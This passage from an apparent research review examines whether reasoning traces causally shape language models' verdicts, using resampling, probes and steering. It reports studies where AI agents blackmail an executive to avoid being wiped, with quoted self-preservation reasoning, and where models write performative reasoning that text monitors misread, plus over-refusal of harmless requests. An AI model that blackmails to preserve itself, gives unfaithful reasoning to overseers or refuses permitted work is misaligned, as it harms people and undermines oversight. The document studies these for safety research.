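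In these backfires, the model chose against the group the cue favored, and its trace typically described the cue as unfair or discriminatory. A reader who took "discriminatory" to mean that the model would return to its usual choice could be wrong, because the model sometimes overcorrected.

When Blandfort and colleagues later asked about the cue, models in 78% of backfire cases across two benchmarks identified it but denied that it had affected them. These denials resemble models' failure to mention hints in factual tests, but they are harder to interpret. A backfire is a shift in the rate over many choices. If a cue moves the rate by 20 points, most of the individual choices would have been the same without it, so many of the denials could be true. This is less of a problem in factual tests, because a model that answers correctly without a hint and then switches to the wrong answer it suggests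 has probably followed it. A cue can also be a legitimate reason on a moral question, since a user's preference may matter to what someone ought to do, though it has no bearing on a fact in chemistry.

The finding that text in the trace can change the output probably carries over to moral verdicts. Hao and colleagues' lists have no correct answer either, and *MoReBench* found that replacing whole traces can change moral choices. The mediation analysis and faithful@k appear untested on moral verdicts. Mistake insertion needs adapting because value judgments contain no arithmetic in which to insert an error. The natural substitute is the negation check that Barez and colleagues propose.

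## Changing the trace and measuring whether the verdict changes

In resampling, researchers cut the trace at some point and let the model write the rest again, instead of inserting an altered sentence. Repeating this many times shows how often the model reaches each verdict from that point. Resampling tests only text that the model might have written anyway.

### Holding the trace fixed

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi used repeated sampling to measure how much refusals depend on the trace. They took 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts from five benchmarks and added 500 more borderline ones for this comparison. Each of four open models wrote five traces per prompt and five answers per trace, for up to 25 answers to each prompt. A judge model scored compliance from the prompt and answer alone, on a scale from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a specific and convincing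 harmful answer).

The team then used standard deviation to compare how widely the scores spread across all the answers to a prompt and across only the answers that follow the same trace. Suppose a prompt has two traces, and every answer after one scores 0 while every answer after the other scores 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 across the prompt but 0 within each trace, so the trace determines the score. If both traces instead led to an even mix of 0s and 1s, both figures would be 0.5, and the choice of trace would make no difference.

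| Model | Average compliance score | Standard deviation, same prompt | Standard deviation, same prompt and trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

For GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation falls to 0.003, so the outcome is almost certain once the trace is complete. A complete trace can include the decision itself, which makes this result less surprising. In one of the paper's examples, before the answer begins, the model classifies a request as disallowed under a policy on illicit behavior and writes that it must refuse.

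The smaller drops are harder to interpret, because five scores usually have a lower standard deviation than 25 scores from the same source. If a model complied at random 10% of the time, regardless of its trace, the expected standard deviation would be about 0.28 for 25 answers and 0.17 for five. This is a 38% drop, the same as Qwen3-8B's. When scores are all 0 or 1, sample size alone can produce a drop of at most about 60%, compared with GPT-OSS-20B's 93%.

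Individual prompts give clearer evidence for the distilled models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote five traces in response to a request about identity theft, and Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled ten answers after each trace. The ten answers after any one trace all received the same score, and the scores for the five traces were 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0.

When the same prompt leads to refusal in one run and compliance in another, the difference must come from the tokens sampled in each run, including any internal computation those tokens set off. Before the first token of the trace, the model's activations are the same in every run because the prompt and weights are the same. The runs diverge only because the model samples tokens partly at random. A decision fixed before the trace would be the same in every run, so it couldn't explain why the verdicts differ.

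This argument doesn't identify which tokens matter or why. The difference that changes the verdict could be a word such as "illegal", but it could also be a pronoun or an early step toward planning an answer. Evaluative words might then appear only because the trace was already heading toward a particular verdict. A lack of variation in the verdict also doesn't prove that the trace has no effect, since a model could reason its way to the same verdict every time.

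### Where the outcome settles

To find where in a trace the model decides, Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts for which the trace clearly drove the outcome. Scores had to vary widely across a prompt's traces (a standard deviation of at least 0.43) but hardly at all within a single trace (0.03 or less). They drew 32 such prompts each for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model wrote a new trace and answer ten times from the prompt alone, then ten times continuing from the first sentence of an existing trace, ten times from the first two sentences, and so on.

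In the distilled model, the outcome often settled after a single sentence, while in GPT-OSS-20B it settled gradually over the trace. The team chose prompts that were sometimes refused and sometimes answered, so these patterns may not hold for ordinary requests, which a model may refuse every time or answer every time.

They then tested the opening sentences more closely by having the distilled model continue from each one 15 times. Two openings for the identity theft request had nearly the same meaning, but one led to an average compliance score of 0.98 and the other to 0.00. The first presented the topic as something the model was trying to work out for itself, and the second as someone else's request. Both named the crime without calling it wrong or harmful. A third opening also attributed the request to someone else and called it "concerning". It scored 0.07, so adding an evaluative word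 did not lower compliance further.

The same difference appears in the other examples. The paper lists 28 openings for six prompts. Nine of the openings describe someone asking for the harmful content, and none of those nine scored above 0.07. The other 19 ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. For these prompts, a reader could predict refusal from the mention of a person asking, without any evaluative word.

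The two framings differ in meaning but not in how they evaluate the request. A model can only refuse a request that comes from someone else, so a trace that treats the task as the model's own problem may lead more naturally to a solution. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B responded similarly to the same openings (1.00 and 0.13 for the first pair). Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models learned these associations from DeepSeek-R1, whose traces they were trained to imitate.

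Later evaluative words could still affect the verdict. Mentioning someone else's request may make the model more likely to write "this is illegal", and that sentence may make it refuse. Resampling from the opening shows which verdict usually follows, but not whether the verdict would be the same without the later evaluations. To find out, researchers would have to keep the opening and remove every later evaluation.

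### Training models to reason about a policy

The contrast between the two models may come from their training. GPT-OSS-20B is the only one of the four with documented deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about written safety policies in its trace. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, describe the usual steps:

1. Developers collect harmful and harmless prompts and label them by safety category, such as harassment or self-harm.
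2. They give a strong reasoning model each prompt together with the relevant policy, and the model writes a trace and an answer.
3. They remove the policy from the prompt and use a reward model, which scores answers, to filter out poor examples.
4. They train the target model to produce the remaining traces and answers from the prompt alone, so it has to learn which policy applies.
5. They often add reinforcement learning, which rewards safer answers.

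Reinforcement learning could strengthen the link between reasoning and verdict, because it rewards traces that lead to good decisions. A distilled model only learns to imitate traces, so it might produce text that resembles deliberation but has little effect on its verdict. Yamaguchi and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation, but the two models also differ in size and in many other aspects of their training.

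Training on policy-based traces doesn't guarantee a stable verdict either. Pathmanathan and Huang trained six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to imitate such traces, then sampled eight answers to each harmful request. Many requests that got an unsafe answer on a single attempt got safe answers in more than half of the eight. The unsafe attempts still tended to include reasoning, so learned safety reasoning doesn't reliably predict refusal. Pathmanathan and Huang attribute these failures to behavior retained from the original model.

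### How often evaluative sentences change a refusal

Ri and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B and three other models without restricting the prompts to those with divided outcomes. They cut traces at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their length and sampled eight final answers from each point. They measured disagreement among the eight as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals, so the measure is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they are evenly split. Average disagreement was already below 0.2 at the 20% mark, and a 95-to-5 split would give about 0.2.

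They conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the trace. But this measure reflects only whether answers from the same point agree. Eight refusals at 20% and eight compliances at 100% would both score 0, even though the rest of the trace had reversed the verdict. Much of the agreement may also come from prompts that a model would always answer the same way.

Removing the entire trace better shows its overall effect. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers per prompt with reasoning and 32 without. The majority verdict stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and whether the prompts were harmful. Reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more often and the other three models comply more often, so it did not consistently help any of them separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

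Their most direct evidence about evaluative language comes from resampling answers just before and just after a trace switches between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of these switches had no statistically significant effect on the verdict. About three quarters of the switches happened when at least 95% of the answers already gave the same verdict, so a sentence such as "but this could be harmful" would often have had little room to change it. When a switch did have a significant effect, it moved the verdict toward the new leaning 87% to 98% of the time. The content of these passages therefore seems to matter when the verdict is still undecided, although the passages may contain plans as well as evaluations.

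Ri and colleagues tested a method called SafePath, which adds a short safety reminder to the start of the trace.

| Model | Complied with harmful requests, before and after | Refused harmless requests, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9%, 68.2% | 6.0%, 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6%, 30.7% | 21.2%, 49.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3%, 31.9% | 38.5%, 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5%, 22.5% | 44.9%, 48.8% |

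The reminder made all four models refuse more often, so text about safety can influence the verdict. But it also raised refusals of harmless requests. In Phi-4-Reasoning, those refusals rose by 33 percentage points, about twice the increase for harmful requests. The model may have treated the reminder as an instruction to be cautious rather than judging for itself that a request was harmful.

### Removing a stated motive for blackmail

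Refusal is a fairly simple verdict, and many requests require little deliberation. Lynch and colleagues devised a blackmail scenario in which an AI agent learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to this scenario. They collected 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B.

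A language model labeled each sentence by its role, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage or making a plan. The self-preservation label covered normative statements about survival, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." A reader would naturally take such a sentence as the motive for the blackmail. To test whether it contributed, the team measured its counterfactual importance:

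1. They cut the trace just before the sentence and had the model continue 100 times.
2. They kept the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning. To judge this, they converted sentences into vectors and treated a pair as different if its similarity was below the median.
3. They sorted the resulting actions into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and compared how often each occurred with and without the original sentence.

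The size of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)],

where P(x) is the probability of action x without the sentence and Q(x) is its probability with the sentence. If removing the sentence changes nothing, the divergence is 0.

This measure can underestimate a sentence's importance, because the model may drop an idea and then write it again later. Macar and colleagues therefore searched each new continuation for the closest match to the original sentence. If the match was close enough, they resampled from there, and repeated this until the idea stayed out of the trace. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. They also calculated a stricter form of importance, using only continuations in which the idea never reappeared.

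Self-preservation statements were the easiest type to remove in all four models, usually disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance on the stricter measure was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, that is roughly equivalent to changing the chance of blackmail from 50% to between 52% and 54%. Plans and statements about leverage, such as noting that the affair could be used against the executive, had more influence and were harder to remove. On the simpler measure, all types were about equally important.

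In a separate test, Macar and colleagues inserted self-preservation statements into traces, and this also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. They suggest that such statements are after-the-fact rationalizations of the decision.

### Whether low importance means that evaluation is idle

The explicit statement had little effect in this experiment, but the motive could still have mattered. The agent is prompted to consider what its situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and the emails describe the coming wipe. An agent that plans to threaten the executive unless he cancels the wipe is already treating the wipe as worth preventing, even if "my survival comes first" is deleted from its trace. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and say it isn't definitive evidence about whether models act to preserve themselves.

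The sample also includes only traces that ended in blackmail, so it would mostly miss evaluations that stopped a model from blackmailing anyone. The comparison also favors plans, because a sentence that specifies a threatening email is much closer to the action than a statement of values is.

Another experiment suggests that ethical language can change what the model does. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into the reasoning trace expressing six kinds of hesitation, including ethical concern ("But is that ethical?"), doubt and a proposal to consider alternatives. They wrote some by hand and took others from another model or from a different trace by the same model. For comparison, they had the model write many possible next sentences at the same point and picked one that expressed the intended hesitation.

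The sentences from elsewhere had little effect on the final action. The sentences the model had written for that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail or whistleblowing entirely. In the blackmail scenario, 11.4% of the sentences written for that point had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with about 25% to 28% of the sentences from elsewhere. A sentence that doesn't fit its context may be easier for the model to ignore or correct.

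These figures combine the six kinds, so they don't isolate the effect of ethical concern. "So maybe a different approach" directly calls for a new plan, while "But is that ethical?" calls for one only if the model answers that the plan is wrong. The method also works only at points where the model has some chance of expressing the hesitation.

The difference between inserted and naturally generated sentences makes the negation check that Barez and colleagues propose harder to interpret. If negating an evaluation doesn't change the verdict, the evaluation may not have influenced it, but the model may also have disregarded the negated sentence because it contradicts the rest of the trace. A better version would sample many assessments from the model at the same point in the trace, select those that disagree, and compare the verdicts that follow.

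Macar and colleagues give a clear example of a sentence that predicts a verdict but barely influences it. They had Qwen3-8B read résumés and decide whether to interview each candidate. When its trace contained "Therefore, the answer is no", the model decided against an interview 99% of the time. But writing that sentence hardly changed the probability of a no, because the earlier reasoning had already made that answer almost certain.

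Even a sentence that sounds like a reason to reject someone can raise the chance of an interview. "So maybe he's overqualified" did so in four of the eight résumés, by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points. The measure compares the chance just after a sentence with the chance just before it, so a tentative criticism could raise the chance if a firmer rejection was likely at that point. Reminders that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised it more, by up to 7.5 points.

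### Changing the language of the reasoning

Another way to alter a trace is to have the model write it in a different language, which replaces every evaluative word at once. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) did this with moral judgments in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*. They asked nine reasoning models whether the narrator had acted wrongly in 847 conflicts from Reddit and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese benchmark. Each model judged every story in both English and Chinese, and for each version was instructed to reason once in English and once in Chinese.

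In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. The verdict was against the parents when the reasoning was in English and for them when it was in Chinese, regardless of the story's language.

On average, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of "acted wrongly" verdicts by 7.16 percentage points for the Reddit stories and 6.88 for the Chinese ones. Changing the story's language shifted it by 3.46 and 3.34 points, respectively. Averaging the paper's rates for individual models gives different figures (11.3 against 7.2 points for the Reddit stories, and 6.2 against 2.0 for the Chinese ones), but the reasoning language still has the larger effect.

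However, changing the reasoning language changed fewer individual verdicts than changing the story's language. Averaged over the nine models, it changed 17.8% of verdicts on Reddit stories and 13.1% on Chinese ones, compared with 18.3% and 16.1% for the story's language. It still had a larger effect on the overall rate because Chinese reasoning tended to make verdicts more lenient, while the changes caused by the story's language largely cancelled out.

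The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the trace. The instruction told the model that it was a native speaker who thinks exclusively in one language, and it applied to the answer as well as the reasoning, so it could have changed the verdict by suggesting a persona. When given the Chinese benchmark's stories in Chinese, Ernie-4.5-21B never followed the instruction to reason in English. Its rate of "acted wrongly" verdicts was still 12 points higher with that instruction than with the instruction to reason in Chinese.

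Among the six models that usually followed the instruction, the reasoning language still had more effect than the story's language, but the gap was smaller (5.17 points against 3.54). In a small test with 30 stories, Li and colleagues also told three models to answer in Chinese but apply the same moral standards as in English. This instruction prevented only 12% to 33% of the changes in verdict. Chinese traces had about a quarter as many characters, partly because Chinese is more compact, but some models may also have reasoned less in Chinese.

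To see whether the content of the reasoning mattered, Li and colleagues compared pairs of English and Chinese traces about the same story. The verdicts differed in 19.3% of all pairs and in 14.5% of the quarter with the most similar traces. The figure fell to 2.9% when the explanations given with the verdicts were also very similar. The drop to 2.9% is weak evidence about the traces, because the models wrote each explanation after the verdict and would explain opposite verdicts differently. A cleaner test would be to translate a finished trace, leave the prompt and the language of the answer unchanged, and resample only the verdict.

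## Reading the answer from activations during reasoning

Resampling from a given point in a trace shows which verdict tends to follow, but it takes many runs and reveals little about what the model has computed so far. A probe measures this more directly by predicting the answer from the model's activations. Researchers apply the probe at successive points in a trace and treat the answer as readable once the probe can usually predict it. They then compare the probe with a text monitor given the same partial trace.

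Like forced answering, reading the answer from activations can help show whether a word such as "harmful" came before or after the verdict settled. But most of this research uses questions with right answers, and a probe can succeed for more than one reason.

### Performative reasoning

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) give the fullest comparison of probes with a text monitor. They studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux mainly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. They call reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its answer internally but keeps writing as if it were still working it out.

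They predicted the model's final answer from partial traces in three ways, starting with an attention probe. A linear probe usually reads the activations at a single token, while an attention probe learns how much weight to give each token so far and predicts the answer from the weighted combination. Averaged over positions in R1's MMLU traces, the attention probe predicted the final answer correctly 88% of the time. A linear probe was correct 32% of the time, compared with 28% for an attention probe trained on random labels. R1 apparently doesn't represent its current answer at every token, so a probe that reads only one token can easily miss it.

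The second method was forced answering. The third used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor. Given the question and the partial trace, it output the answer the model seemed likely to give, or "N/A" if there was no clear sign. It was instructed to look for phrases such as "this is the best option" and "this is unlikely", and to treat neutral discussion of an option as no evidence. These phrases are evaluative language, though about answers rather than conduct.

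On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the start, and the monitor caught up much later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarize the difference as a performativity rate. They divide each trace into 20 equal parts, fit a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, and calculate

rate = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|.

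A rate near 0 means further text helps the probe and the monitor about equally. A high rate usually means the monitor is still picking up the answer from text that no longer helps the probe. The same calculation works with forced answering in place of the probe.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
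| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between recall and derivation is very large for R1 and smaller for GPT-OSS. The probe was also less reliable on GPT-OSS, predicting only 51% of its final answers on GPQA-Diamond. Because the rate compares slopes, it doesn't directly measure how early an answer becomes readable. A probe that never worked would also have a flat curve, and would produce a high rate if the monitor improved. R1's probe on MMLU clearly worked, so a failed probe doesn't explain the high rate there.

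Part of the gap comes from the monitor's instructions, which were not to solve the question itself and to answer "N/A" when in doubt. On an easy question, a capable model could often guess R1's answer without reading any of the trace. The high rate on MMLU therefore shows that the answer becomes clear late in the trace, not that an outside observer couldn't have predicted it.

When the team stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of R1's MMLU score with 68% fewer tokens, so the later text usually added little accuracy. In smaller models distilled from R1, answers to the same questions were harder to read from the activations at the start, presumably because those models can answer fewer of them without reasoning. Whether reasoning is performative therefore depends on how hard the question is for the model.

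### Changes of mind

Phrases such as "wait, let me reconsider" were less common in R1's confident traces than in its others, which suggests that the model does not write them only for show. Boppana and colleagues picked out the R1 traces on MMLU in which the probe started at 90% confidence or more and never fell below that (215 of 522). Reconsiderations occurred in 1.5% of the steps in these traces and 3.3% of the steps in the others. With backtracking and sudden realizations included, the rates were 2.0% and 4.5% for R1 and 5.3% and 9.6% for GPT-OSS.

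The paper's abstract claims that these moments occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts in belief, which overstates a difference of about two to one. The comparison group also includes every trace that dipped below 90%, whether its confidence shifted a lot or stayed low. But the result suggests that reconsidering is a sign of real uncertainty, in line with van Nuenen and Sachdeva's finding that moral re-checking goes with unstable verdicts.

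Two of R1's traces show the contrast. On a question about what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe gave R1's answer over 90% confidence by the end of the prompt. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python 3, the probe first favored an answer that would be right in Python 2. When R1's reasoning identified the difference between the versions, the text and the probe's prediction changed together.

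That close match in timing did not hold generally. The team looked for changes of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's confidence and checked whether a reconsideration followed within ten steps. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often after such a change as at other times, but on GPQA-Diamond it did not. In GPT-OSS, some comparisons suggested that the written reconsideration came before the internal change. The results also depended heavily on the window length and the threshold for a change. They don't show whether writing "wait" helps cause the internal change or results from it.

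### Steps written after the answer has settled

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared models' internal and written progress at each reasoning step. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to activations from earlier layers to convert them into token probabilities. They counted a model as committed at a step if the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3, and the trace as having reached the answer if the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the text so far. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the two measures matched on 61.9% of steps.

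The results varied widely around the average. On MMLU-Pro, four of the models matched on about 90% of steps and the other five on 13% to 25%. Qwen2.5 was in the high group at 7 and 32 billion parameters but in the low group at 14 billion, which looks more like a quirk of the measurement than a difference in how the models reason. The signals are also rough, because a trace counts as "arriving" as soon as it mentions the correct answer, even in a sentence that casts doubt on it, and commitment to a wrong answer doesn't count as commitment.

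In 58.0% of about 168,000 mismatches, the internal signal barely moved. Li, Yang and colleagues call these steps "confabulated" and interpret most of them as text written after the model had settled on its answer. When they replaced the text of these steps with text from elsewhere, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. Cutting the trace at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random cut will sometimes fall before the model has found the answer.

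Traces also tended to match the internal signal less on tasks where reasoning improved accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42), though one planning benchmark accounts for much of this correlation. So a trace can improve accuracy a lot and still be a poor guide to when the model reached its answer.

### Answers readable before the trace begins

A probe can also look for the answer before the model has written anything. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five chat models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, which they told to reason step by step. The questions had two possible answers, which can be treated as "yes" and "no". At the last token of the prompt, the team averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for those it answered "no":

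w = μ(yes) − μ(no).

They then scored each new question by how closely its activations aligned with the direction w. To test whether the models' answers depended on their reasoning, they took 50 correct responses per model and task. They replaced the reasoning in these responses with either an ellipsis or similar reasoning that implied the wrong answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

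| Task | AUROC before the trace | Answer changed, reasoning removed | Answer changed, wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this action appropriate? | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Is this sentence about sports plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

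The answer was hardest to read in advance on the logic task, where reasoning generally improved accuracy most. Even there, three of the models almost never changed their answers when the reasoning was removed, so a weak probe result is not good evidence that a model lacks an early answer. The last column shows that an early answer can still change, since models that could recognize an anachronism without reasoning usually followed wrong reasoning to a wrong answer.

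To test whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues steered the model by adding multiples of w to its activations at every token it generated. This flipped answers more often than adding an equally large vector at right angles to w. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, an earlier version of the paper, reports a flip rate of over 50% in its abstract, while the later abstract reports only that steering "often" flips answers.

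The steered traces show that evaluative words can change to match a verdict. Qwen2.5-1.5B originally judged "telling on people" to be inappropriate. When researchers steered its activations toward "yes", it wrote that telling on people is also known as whistleblowing and is generally seen as "commendable". The word fits the new verdict, but the steering produced both.

Cox and colleagues call it confabulation when a model invents a false premise to support the steered answer. In other cases, the premises were true but the answer didn't follow from them. In 108 of 200 randomly sampled flipped answers, a judge model found both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow.

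The steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have directly affected the choice of "yes" or "no" instead of changing an earlier decision that the model then kept throughout the trace. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this. When they repeated the experiments on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, the early answer was much harder to read on every task except anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect compared with the control vector.

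Other reasoning models do show early decisions about actions. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B as they chose whether to call a software tool or reply without one. Before the first token of the trace, a linear probe predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. The probe's accuracy dipped about 5% of the way into the trace and then recovered. The early prediction agreed with the prediction at the end of the trace more than 80% of the time.

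At the strongest setting, steering changed between 11% and 79% of these decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. In one example, a user asks the model to play a song, but the only available tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explains that it can't play music. When steered toward using a tool, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100. As in the earlier study, the steering continued throughout the response.

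The prompt may account for much of the early predictability. The list of tools usually makes it obvious whether a suitable one exists, so a classifier that read only the prompt might also do well. High accuracy before the trace begins could mean that the model has already decided, or that it has recognized the features of the prompt that will lead to its decision.

### The word about to be written

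A probe that reads activations in the middle of a trace can predict the final answer just by detecting the next word. A model's activations must contain the information needed to produce the next token, so when a trace compares several candidates, the activations just before each name carry information about that name. If that candidate happens to be the final answer, the probe can succeed whether or not the final answer is already determined.

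Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, measured this effect in November 2026 on an artificial task in which a model applies rules to find the right candidate. They told Qwen3.5-4B to write out its reasoning, with its built-in thinking mode off. The probe identified the answer 18.2% of the time, about chance, sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named it. Accuracy rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after the answer appeared. Someone who saw only the peak might conclude that the model had just settled on its answer.

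To separate the two explanations, they looked at the token just before the reasoning first named a wrong candidate, using only traces that had not yet named the right one. At that position, they trained one probe to predict the next candidate named and another to predict the final answer. The first was right 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% by chance. The second was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6%. The difference between the two gains is

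(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 0.58. In an exploratory test on Qwen3.5-4B, the name the model was about to write was largely separate from its eventual conclusion. When the researchers replaced the activations before one candidate's name with those from before another's, the model named the other candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the swap.

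In a counterexample from the same study, Han and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B MMLU questions with thinking mode on and used an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. At points where the next option named was not the final answer, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points at one of the two layers they examined, while the probe for the next option beat its baseline by only 23. The final answer was readable even before the trace had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%, so its predictions didn't merely reflect the correct answers.

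The word the model is about to write therefore doesn't account for every early answer, and it explains the main MMLU result in *Reasoning Theater* poorly. The two experiments differ in model, task, positions and type of probe, and an attempt to vary these separately failed because some of the probes didn't train properly. Han and colleagues recommend that any study using a probe to determine when a model decides also train a second probe to predict the next candidate named.

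Moral reasoning is especially prone to this problem because the verdict is often an evaluative word. In a trace that reads "some would call this wrong, but it is acceptable", a probe for the verdict "wrong" might respond strongly just before the word "wrong", even though the final verdict is "acceptable". A probe for refusal could likewise respond before "I should refuse" in a trace that ends in compliance. The control would compare the probe's readings just before verdict words that contradict the final verdict with its readings just before those that match it.

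### A decision that becomes readable late

Unlike the early tool decisions, the decision studied in *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) could be predicted well only late in the trace. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and had to decide whether an assistant should speak up, for instance to correct a mistake, or stay silent. Before the trace, a linear probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.66, close to the 0.63 of a classifier that read only the conversation. The probe's AUROC was still between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the trace, and reached 0.976 at the end.

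When they fine-tuned the same model to decide without reasoning, a probe at the end of the prompt reached 0.997. So the prompt contained the information needed for an early decision, but the reasoning version didn't seem to use it in the same way. The reasoning also had some effect on the decision. The model's choices were closer to those it made with the full trace when it kept the first half of the trace than when it had meaningless filler of the same length.

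The jump at the end is hard to interpret because by then the model has usually written its conclusion and is about to output the decision. The low values before the jump are more informative, but they come from only 196 examples and from linear probes on single tokens, the kind that failed on R1's traces. These figures use shortened conversations; full-length ones also showed a modest early signal beyond what the text revealed.

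Mendi and Bent also trained a probe to identify what kind of contribution the conversation called for, such as a correction or a definition. The probe was right 51% of the time before the trace and 34% at the end, compared with 20% by chance. The model seems to have recognized the type of situation early and settled what to do late. Similarly, a model may recognize that a request is harmful without any reasoning, while the decision to help or refuse remains open.

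### Whether moral verdicts resemble recall or derivation

As of December 2026, Cox and colleagues seem to have published the only test that reads moral verdicts from activations before the reasoning begins. They asked models whether everyday actions are appropriate. Their results suggest that such verdicts behave like easy recall. The probe predicted the verdicts almost perfectly, and removing the reasoning barely affected accuracy and changed at most one answer in 50.

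But these were brief descriptions of actions, such as "keeping things clean", and many need no deliberation. A reader who saw only the question could predict many of the answers, and the study doesn't compare the probe with a baseline that uses only the question. The direction the probe found also seems to represent approval in general. The words most associated with it included "harmless" and "benign" at one end for one model, and "unacceptable" and "inappropriate" at the other end for others. A model could represent that an action sounds bad without having reached a verdict on a case where the considerations conflict.

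The result also doesn't carry over straightforwardly to reasoning models, because the early signal was much weaker in GPT-OSS 20B. The early signal for refusals falls somewhere in between. Ri and colleagues could predict refusals fairly well from the first token of the trace, while Chan and colleagues' probe improved steadily as the trace went on. Both studies pooled many requests, so some of the early accuracy must come from differences between the requests.

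When a model's verdict on the same prompt varies between runs, no probe can predict from the activations before the trace which verdict a given run will reach, because those activations are identical across runs. In this one respect, moral questions with divided verdicts must resemble questions whose answers the model derives while reasoning more than questions whose answers it recalls, even if the first sentence of the trace determines the verdict.

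No published study appears to have used a probe to track the verdict through a reasoning model's own trace on moral dilemmas. Huang and colleagues trained probes on moral reasoning, but to identify ethical frameworks rather than verdicts. In Llama, the framework was easiest to read at the third of the four prescribed steps, where the models tended to converge on consequences. This could reflect the content of the text as much as a developing judgment.

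A direct test would use dilemmas ranging from obvious to evenly balanced, sample many traces for each, and train an attention probe to predict the model's own verdict. It would compare the probe with a text monitor and with a reader who sees only the dilemma, and check that the probe isn't just detecting the next evaluative word. If moral verdicts follow the pattern of factual ones, the obvious cases should resemble R1 on MMLU, and the probe should predict the verdict from the start, before the moral language appears. In the balanced cases, the probe and the monitor should improve together as the reasoning proceeds.

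## How models represent evaluation and refusal internally

Probes don't show which parts of a model produce its verdict or whether those parts respond to evaluative words. Researchers have investigated this by removing or altering individual components and observing how the verdict changes. Much of this work uses short prompts with no reasoning trace, so it is better evidence of how a model processes a word like "morally" than of what effect the word has far into a trace.

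### One circuit for many kinds of judgment

Suppose a model reads "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" and gives a higher probability to "justified" than to "wrong" as the next word. The component responsible for this difference could be responding to the moral content, to the fact that the sentence judges someone's conduct, or simply to the word "morally". *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these possibilities in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

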